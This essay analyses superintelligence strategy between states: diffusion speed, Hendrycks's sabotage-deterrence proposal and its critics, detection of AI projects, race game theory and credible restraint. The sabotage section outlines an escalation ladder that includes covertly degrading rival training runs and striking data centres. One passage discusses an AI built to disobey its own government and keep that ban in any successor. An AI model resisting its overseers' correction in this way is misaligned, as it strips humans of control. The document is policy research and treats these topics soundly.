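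The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. Electric motors show why the last stage can take a long time. Factory owners who only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever it was most useful, a change that took around forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need time to adapt to AI as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

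Fearon imagines that AI produces a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, set up production and fit the drones into the armed forces, which involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things and don't share all they know. He suspects that the country that best reorganises its defence industry will gain the most militarily, and that success at this depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, assumes that AGI would need more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces.

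### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI might be able to retrain the workers who use it and redesign the factories where it is installed, which electric motors could not do. In their review of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly that its self-replication could drive diffusion. If so, a country would need far less of the skill infrastructure Ding describes, because it could copy a trained AI engineer as often as its computers allowed instead of waiting for universities to produce human engineers.

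Fearon's account of the drone swarm suggests a reply. A shortage of skill is only one cause of delay, and AI does less to reduce the others. It might plan an army's reorganisation in an afternoon, but generals who stood to lose their commands would still object. New factories take time to build, and a cautious government will want to test new weapons before it depends on them.

This reply is convincing for armies and hospitals but less so for work done entirely on computers, such as AI research, where a firm can replace one program with another overnight. The first premise of the dominance view, that AI speeds up its own development, requires rapid adoption in only a few laboratories, which have every reason to want it. Slow adoption elsewhere is a better objection to the third premise, that the leader can turn better AI into weapons and industrial production before its rivals catch up. But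 some of those delays come from choices that a sufficiently frightened government could change. Ukraine, for example, adopted drones far faster during a war than most armies do in peacetime.

### If only one of the two arguments is right

Nuclear deterrence could survive even if AI spread very quickly. Within ten years the leading state might have an economy many times larger than its rival's and an army that would win any conventional battle, but it still could not occupy the rival's capital without risking its own cities.

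Slow adoption could also preserve the balance for a while, even if AI eventually made it possible to disarm a nuclear power. The leader would first have to build the necessary sensors, missiles and defences, and its rivals could use those years to hide their weapons better or copy the technology. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Rivals could see a huge construction programme, but they might not notice software that suddenly got much more out of intelligence the leader had already collected, because it would need no new factories. Lalwani agrees that very fast progress in AI could change their conclusion about deterrence. Even then, Winter-Levy expects testing, bureaucracy and political caution to slow governments down, though he doesn't claim to know by how much.

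Slow adoption would also help countries that nuclear deterrence does not protect. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear-armed ally would have little else to protect it from a stronger neighbour while it caught up in AI.

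## The view that rivals should deter a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to defeat its nuclear weapons could try to stop the rival from building it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter each other by threatening such sabotage. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other.

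### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state watching a rival get close to superintelligence. The state may not survive if the rival loses control of the system, or even if the rival keeps control, because the rival could use the system to dominate it. The state therefore has a strong reason to act before the rival finishes building the system.

If states can reliably control AI, the danger of a project escaping control disappears and only the danger of domination remains, so fewer states have a motive for sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the proposal, says that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned about a project that might escape control. Allies would presumably worry less about one that reliably obeyed a friendly government.

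The original paper said the world was already approaching Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because advanced AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that such projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which the same authors wrote for TIME, makes the softer claim that MAIM will probably become the default as countries wake up to the danger.

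The softer claim fits the evidence better. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis asks why states haven't already gone beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. MIRI has no objection in principle to enforcement by force, since its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international ban on advanced AI, with airstrikes on data centres that break it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, writes that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. They are probably right, but these preparations don't show that states have a policy on when to attack.

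The threatened attacks form a ladder of escalation. A state begins with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It may then covertly degrade a training run, so that the model turns out worse and its developers perhaps blame their own mistakes. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down, as MIRI notes, and lets the attacker see whether the milder measures are enough.

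Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want governments to explain in advance which projects would provoke them and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They want data centres built far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and to find ways to show rivals that data centres running consumer services are harmless. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify.

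### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh an action's gains even if it succeeds, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the action fail. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) relies on punishment, since retaliation doesn't save the cities that the first strike destroyed. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies mostly on denial, because its main threat is to keep a rival from ever getting superintelligence.

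| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | The attacker's cities and people | An AI project, and other targets if the conflict escalates |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| When the threatening state acts | After the attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
| How likely the action is to work | Very likely, if enough weapons survive | Unknown |
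| Whether the target can hit back | Yes, but both countries are already in a nuclear war | Yes, with its armed forces intact |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made MAD effective, including an unmistakable trigger, clear knowledge of who attacked, and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that MAIM lacks some of these features and may or may not have the others. Mazarr goes further and says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because it makes striking first the policy when peace had depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

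Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two arrangements differ but deny that this is a flaw. They argue that a saboteur doesn't need to be able to survive an attack and respond, because nobody has attacked it yet, and that the target doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent either way. They call MAIM a form of pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most such attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the target would not be about to strike.

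Their reply answers some of the seven points but doesn't address the last row of the table. A country that has lost a data centre still has its missiles and submarines. It could retaliate by sabotaging the saboteur's AI projects, which is the "mutual" part of MAIM, but that would matter little to a saboteur such as Russia, which has few advanced projects to lose.

### The lack of a clear trigger

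AI improves a little at a time, so a rival may see no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to start a war over. If the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence, China might struggle to decide which month's progress justified an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable red line is the point at which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. They call this an intelligence recursion and distinguish it from current research, in which AI assists people.

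MIRI considers this line too late, because it leaves very little time between the violation and a decisive advantage. MIRI also considers it too blurred. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, so a company could approach the line without aiming for it. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it better tools. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. If that turns out to be wrong, states could agree on an earlier line.

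They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what a jet would have to do before NATO shot it down, and it would probably take more risks if it knew that NATO would never fire.

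These are good examples of vague threats that deter deliberate acts. A government knows when it is attacking a power grid, but it might not know that it is making a bid for dominance if the bid consists of hundreds of small decisions in several private companies. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage and guesses what it means, so an attack disguised as a technical fault would be useless as a warning.

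### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Even if everyone knew where the line was, a rival might cross it expecting to recover from the attack. MIRI observes that developers track a model's performance closely during training. If sabotage corrupts the model, they can go back to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A similar attack on AI hardware would have to work on different kinds of equipment run by different organisations, and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power.

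In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. He admits that the sample is small. The results also reflect what players and referees believe sabotage can do, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Physical attacks could do more damage, but they would have to hit many targets. Michael Mazarr recalls that he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, all of RAND, argued in an earlier critique that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that owners could rebuild destroyed data centres or move the work elsewhere.

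Doubts about whether sabotage would work weaken deterrence by denial more than they would weaken deterrence by punishment. Rehman and his co-authors, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to give the project up in advance. Suppose a government values dominance at twenty times what it would spend on the attempt, and would lose only that spending if it failed. The attempt is worth making unless sabotage works more than 95 per cent of the time. Threatening wider punishment would lower that threshold, but MIRI warns that it would also turn MAIM into a more dangerous kind of deterrence, with a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

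Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that keeps racing anyway. The rival must spend money and time protecting its project, which leaves less for research. Other governments can also infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate or open its projects to scrutiny, and they can prepare.

A better reply is that a delay may be all the saboteur needs. A reader defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that the danger comes from the gap between two countries' AI rather than from how advanced either country's AI is. On this view, stealing a model also counts as maiming, because it narrows the gap. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to the leading American projects would have eliminated the lead.

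A saboteur would have to attack again whenever the target regained its lead, and each attack would give the target another reason to retaliate. Delay also does little for countries that are years behind. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state like Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Whether a state would risk war with a nuclear power

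China would risk war with the United States if it bombed a data centre in Virginia, and even a cyberattack might be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. An attack would also break a strong norm, since most governments regard training AI as legitimate business and firing missiles at another country's companies as an act of war.

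Hendrycks and Khoja think this norm will change once governments understand what is at stake. They compare the idea to MAD, which would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. In their view, a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which makes sabotage a form of self-defence. They also expect the saboteur to start with mild measures and leave room for negotiation.

But the American threat of nuclear retaliation, which they cite as evidence that ambiguous deterrence works, also weakens their argument. If that threat has protected the American power grid from cyberattack, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

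Sabotage is also hard to time. Early in a rival's project, the saboteur's own nuclear weapons still protect it from massive retaliation, but it has little evidence that the project is dangerous enough to justify an attack. Later the evidence is better, but the rival may already have AI that can block the attack. Mazarr says that whichever side reached superintelligence before being attacked could in effect prevent the other's sabotage. A government that understood this would be tempted to attack early, on weak evidence.

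Delaney assigns rough probabilities to these doubts. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The whole sequence therefore has a probability of about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and the first depends heavily on whether Chinese leaders agree with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive. If they do, they have much less reason to risk sabotage.

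### The incentive to hide and fortify

Threatening to attack AI projects that are visible and vulnerable gives their owners a reason to hide and protect them. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could do this by fortifying its projects, concealing how advanced they are, and promising massive retaliation against any saboteur. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation.

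Fortifying AI projects could also push a saboteur to escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. A state with no intermediate options would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against a powerful state would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind its competitors. They add that a state that did it anyway, while refusing to negotiate, would reveal its belligerence. Protection would slow a project, but companies and governments also have innocent reasons to protect AI. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep powerful models away from terrorists. The compromise would be security good enough to stop criminals but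 not a major power's intelligence service. Delaney lists something like this among the policies that would support MAIM, but an American official would probably struggle to defend it to Congress.

Some analysts at RAND think fortification would make war less likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter conflict by making its whole AI industry more resilient. Mazarr also recommends dispersing and concealing parts of it. If a first strike can't accomplish much, a rival has less reason to attempt one. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, fear that a rival who can't sabotage a project will panic. Which view is more justified depends partly on whether the rival believes that a single AI project could end its independence.

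### What a rival can see without permission

The largest AI projects are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a data centre with several times as many chips uses about as much power as a small city. Satellites can photograph its construction and the transmission lines leading to it, and detect its waste heat.

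A government can also look for a rival's AI project by tracking chips. Even a secret state project probably buys them through a supply chain that outsiders can trace at some point. Data centres contain many other specialised components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that information from the suppliers of these components could reveal hidden sites. Intercepted network traffic may show patterns typical of a large training run.

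Spies, whistleblowers and careless employees may also reveal what a company is doing, and so may the movements of its scientists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. Finally, several leading Chinese firms let anyone download their models, so American analysts can test them directly, although the firms may have better ones they haven't released.

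Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. At the power draw given above, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,700 H100s, so 13 such sites could hold 100,000. A 0.1-megawatt site could run fewer than 80 H100s, but from outside, its power use looks like that of a large hotel, a hospital or a supermarket with many refrigerators. Electricity records might help identify it, but a rival's power companies are unlikely to share them.

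A determined state might hide a large site too. The reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government could perhaps use similar reactors to power a concealed data centre off the grid. It would still need to get rid of the heat and stop the builders from revealing the site.

A country's chips and data centers show how much computing it can do, but not how effectively it uses that computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much as computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

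Internal use is at least as hard to see. A data centre could switch from answering customers' questions to running automated AI researchers without looking any different in satellite images. Only someone with access to the company or its computers could tell the difference. AI Frontiers judges American companies easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, which have closer ties to a government that monitors its citizens and puts far fewer limits on counterintelligence. If so, Beijing might have a fairly good idea of what American companies were doing, while Washington would have to guess about Chinese ones.

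### How a mistaken detection could cause a war

In one example from AI Frontiers, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing for superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States orders sabotage, and China retaliates against what it sees as unprovoked aggression. The United States could also make the opposite mistake and miss a powerful new model design, in which case it would not order sabotage and China would reach superintelligence first.

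A state can't easily reduce both the risk of attacking unnecessarily and the risk of missing a real bid for dominance. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of attempting a bid in a given year, and intelligence agencies would detect 90 per cent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. An alarm would then have only about a one in three chance of being real. Waiting for better evidence would prevent some unnecessary attacks but let more real bids through.

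Each government also has to consider what the other believes. If Washington thinks a false alarm is about to lead Beijing to sabotage American AI, it may strike first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that this would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Mazarr repeats the point in his later essay.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is fair if frightened states would sabotage each other anyway, since clearer rules and better information can then only help. But under MAIM a false alarm could set off an attack that a government had already promised to make, whereas in an ordinary race it might lead that government to spend more on its own AI.

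They also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would reduce mistakes. MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and under this plan it can detect them only after the threat has worked. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could detect violations of that line much more easily, but respecting it would mean giving up many of the benefits of advanced AI.

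### Whether sabotage has become harder since 2025

In December 2025 Delaney still described computing power as very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. He also thought developers might be able to continue in fortified underground sites, or by training one model across several places, known as distributed training. Mazarr expects computing power to come increasingly from linked systems of chips. The estimates of data centre numbers above date from 2023, so they don't measure how far construction since then has spread the work out.

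More sites make a missile attack harder, but not necessarily every kind of sabotage. Corrupted software could reach many sites through the network that connects them, and blocking the supply of new chips would affect all of them.

Training one very large model usually requires many chips in constant communication, which favours a few big sites. Once the model exists, its owner can keep copies anywhere and run them in separate buildings. An intelligence recursion would need a great deal of computing power, but its thousands of AI researchers wouldn't all have to be in one place. Destroying the training site would therefore be less effective at stopping a recursion than at preventing the model from being trained.

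Better algorithms also help the target, by making its project much easier to hide. Suppose they cut the computing needed to reach some dangerous level of capability to a third of the previous year's amount each year. A project that needed 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 two years later, and those would draw only about 14 megawatts. But the hidden project wouldn't necessarily give its owner a lead unless the algorithms were secret, because a rival with the same algorithms and larger data centres could get further still.

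Sabotage has therefore probably become less useful for keeping a country below a fixed level of capability. It may still help keep two rivals close in capability, as long as the leader depends on large sites and neither country has a secret breakthrough in algorithms.

### What would make the threat stabilising

For the threat to discourage a race, a state must expect not to be sabotaged if it doesn't cross the line. If the United States expected China to sabotage its AI projects no matter what, it would have no reason to hold back and a strong reason to hide them. China would also have to restrain its own AI. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, and would be more willing to accept a slowdown that applied to both.

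For this deterrence to work, the intelligence recursion would have to take months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, and rivals would have to notice it early. If it took days or weeks, a government might not even have time to confirm what was happening. States would also need reliable ways to sabotage an AI project without doing much other damage, and the target would have to be willing to lose the project rather than go to war over it.

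*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is fairly optimistic about some of this, because states can improve their ability to see and sabotage rivals' projects. But only the target can take some of the most useful steps. The United States would have to build its data centres in remote places, leave them open to Chinese cyberattack and let China learn what they were being used for, and China would have to do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The version that two hostile governments could adopt without trusting each other is therefore also the most likely to provoke an attack.

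## The view that states should reassure their rivals and build resilience

The fourth view holds that a government might tolerate a rival's powerful AI if it had good reason to believe the rival would never use it to destroy or subjugate other countries. Its supporters therefore want leading states to reassure their rivals. They also want these states to make their own societies and AI industries so hard to cripple that nobody would gain much by attacking them.

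### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the proposal for an American Manhattan Project by granting its two assumptions and asking what else follows from them. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which must include the ability to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

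If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited war to stop it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The United States might hide its project, which would be very difficult at the necessary scale. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race, but that would require the race to be very close.

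Better security wouldn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, China will keep up and the United States will gain little by hurrying. If they can't, China has more reason to attack. Moving the project to a few well-guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in a single strike.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, or that a few people might use it to rule the winning country. Reliable control would not stop a few people from seizing power, but that danger may do little to discourage leaders from racing if they expect to hold the power themselves.

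An advocate of racing could accept all this and reply that losing the race would be worse. Whether that reply works depends on whether the rival would also hold back.

### How reliable control changes the incentives

People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other will, and to race if the other won't. The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the usual description for AI, though it accepts it for nuclear weapons.

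In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make cooperation possible.

But their payoffs already include the dangers of a race, one of which is loss of control. The invented numbers below illustrate how one state's payoffs change when that danger disappears.

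| This state | Its rival | Controllable AI | Add a shared risk of losing control | Add a risk of war only if one side races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Holds back | Races | −10 | −30 | −30 |
| Races | Races | −2 | −22 | −2 |

If AI is controllable and there is no other danger, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always better for each. Racing gives a state a payoff of 10 rather than 0 if its rival holds back, and −2 rather than −10 if its rival races.

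The next column subtracts 20 from every outcome in which anyone races, to represent the risk that somebody loses control and both countries suffer. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back, because 0 is better than −10, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. This makes the game a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back if it is more than about 44 per cent confident that its rival will.

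Reliable control can therefore remove a motive for cooperation, even though it makes the world safer in other ways. Katzke and Futerman give a supporting example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cares mainly about national survival will build the superintelligence. If the risk of losing control fell to zero, it would have even more reason to build it.

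### Whether the risk of war could supply another motive

War would also hurt both countries, and reliable control of AI doesn't rule it out. In the illustration, when one country holds back, the other does best to hold back too only if racing alone would bring an expected loss from war of more than 10. If each side would lose 100 in a war, a chance of war slightly above 10 per cent would be enough.

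However, the danger of war may be greater in some kinds of race than in others. A government has most reason to attack if its rival is racing and it can't keep up. It has less reason if both sides are racing and both think they can win. The last column of the table therefore subtracts 20 only when one state races alone. Holding back is still the best reply to a rival that holds back, but a state now needs to be about 74 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before doing the same. Counting the risk of war this way gives both governments a reason to cooperate, but it also makes racing together look fairly safe.

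A model from RAND allows for several shared dangers at once. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that each choose either an ordinary pace of development or a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff B. If either country chooses the faster pace, both payoffs fall by c.

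When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that stays at the ordinary pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual caution becomes stable, as in the trust dilemma. For example, suppose coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, and a cautious country has a 25 per cent chance against one that accelerates. The gain from accelerating is then 20, so mutual caution is stable if c is above 20.

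The cost c can include instability between great powers and the misuse of AI to create new weapons, as well as loss of control. Reliable control would reduce this cost but not eliminate it. The cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this would change the game. Unlike Katzke and Futerman, they also don't let the countries agree to go without AGI, so countries that cooperate still race, but more slowly, and one of them still wins.

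In an extended version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. But future benefits count for less when the game may be about to end, so an agreement that had worked for years might collapse once both governments thought AGI was close.

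A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It starts with a game in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but both sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or possible pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when the model includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Reliable control would remove misalignment but not misuse or proliferation, since an obedient AI would also obey a terrorist who got hold of it.

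The two RAND papers treat conflict differently. Abraham and colleagues count great-power instability as a downside that can discourage a country from accelerating. In Root's model, the possibility of attack gives each side another reason to compete. Both effects are plausible, and which one prevails probably depends on whether a government thinks it can avoid war by slowing down. If it expects an attack anyway, the risk of war gives it no reason to slow down.

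### What makes a promise of restraint believable

Patell and Guest ask how a country could reassure its rivals without giving up powerful AI. They argue that restraint is in America's interest, because a war with China would do the United States severe harm even if it were likely to win. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to preserve strategic stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

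A private promise is weak evidence because anyone can make one. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which either reveal something about a state's intentions or change what it will want to do later. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | Dominance may be worth more than a good reputation |
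| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to keep funding that work | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the money | A deposit that it forfeits if it attacks | The deposit may be too small |

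All four face what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful. Suppose a government would lose 5 points from the damage to its reputation if it broke a pledge, but gain 100 from dominating its rivals. An aggressive government would make the pledge, wait until its AI was ready, and then break it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

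Patell and Guest use a simple model to work out how large the penalty for breaking a promise must be. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival can either attack first or trust the state's promise. The rival doesn't know whether the state is restrained or aggressive. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance, both types of state can make the promise and keep it, so the rival can trust the promise even though it never learns which type it faces.

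Sunk and instalment costs can't do this because they are the same whether or not the state keeps its promise. They also reveal little about its intentions. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, because it expects to dominate other states afterwards, so it should be at least as willing to accept these costs.

Even an honest signal of a government's aims may become outdated because those aims can change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. Regular diplomacy can help by giving rivals newer evidence of those aims, but it can't show them how the government will behave with far more power. This uncertainty is another case of the commitment problem, which can lead to war even between states that fully understand each other's present intentions.

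### Guarantees that remove the option of dominance

A state could try to make it impossible to use its AI to threaten a rival's survival. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It could limit what the AI is able to do or what it is willing to do.

A guarantee about ability might rule out AI that can design superweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. But these abilities may develop as a by-product of general intelligence, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. An AI without obviously dangerous skills could still help scientists make discoveries that armed forces later turn into weapons. Preventing this might mean giving up much useful research.

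Under a guarantee about willingness, the AI would refuse such tasks even if its operator asked for them. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how they want an AI to behave, and train the AI to follow it. But current training methods don't always work, and users often find ways around refusals.

A controllable AI would follow the specification only until its operator changed it, so a government that banned attacks on China could lift the ban a year later. A permanent ban would require an AI that could disobey its government and would refuse to help build a successor without the same ban. Patell and Guest warn that mistakes in such an AI's goals could be harder to correct, and that somebody might use the same technique to lock in malicious principles.

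Rivals would have to check the guarantee too. They would need evidence that the AI systems they knew about were harmless, and that there were no powerful systems they didn't know about. Ruling out unknown systems is especially difficult, because it might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

### Two measures that could make restraint more credible

One fairly ordinary measure would be to strengthen Congress's control over first strikes. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. Presidents have found ways around this. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war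 in the constitutional sense.

Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. They would also reduce the exceptions that let presidents tell only a few members of Congress about covert action, or delay telling the intelligence committees. A president who ignored these rules would face more political backlash, so the law would help to constrain the government.

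The law would need careful wording. A bill proposed in 2014 would have applied to combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so similar wording might not cover it. Congress might also approve of the attack. Passing the law to reassure China could backfire too, since it might suggest that the United States was close to having AI weapons.

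A more radical measure would be to keep many American AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This would be a reducible cost, which the United States could recover over time by using the chips, as long as it did not attack. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because they would remain useful there, whereas a cash deposit would eventually have to be returned, and an aggressive government could then attack.

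It is hard to know how many chips would be enough. If AI made the United States vastly richer, the country might be able to replace them easily. The United States might also try to recapture them, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The host would need a lot of courage to destroy the property of a country that had just disarmed a nuclear power. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

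### How much reassurance would be enough

None of these measures would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would achieve dominance and use it to destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest think such certainty is unlikely, because a rival would have to believe that lasting dominance was possible, that the United States was on course to achieve it, and that the US government would want to use it this way.

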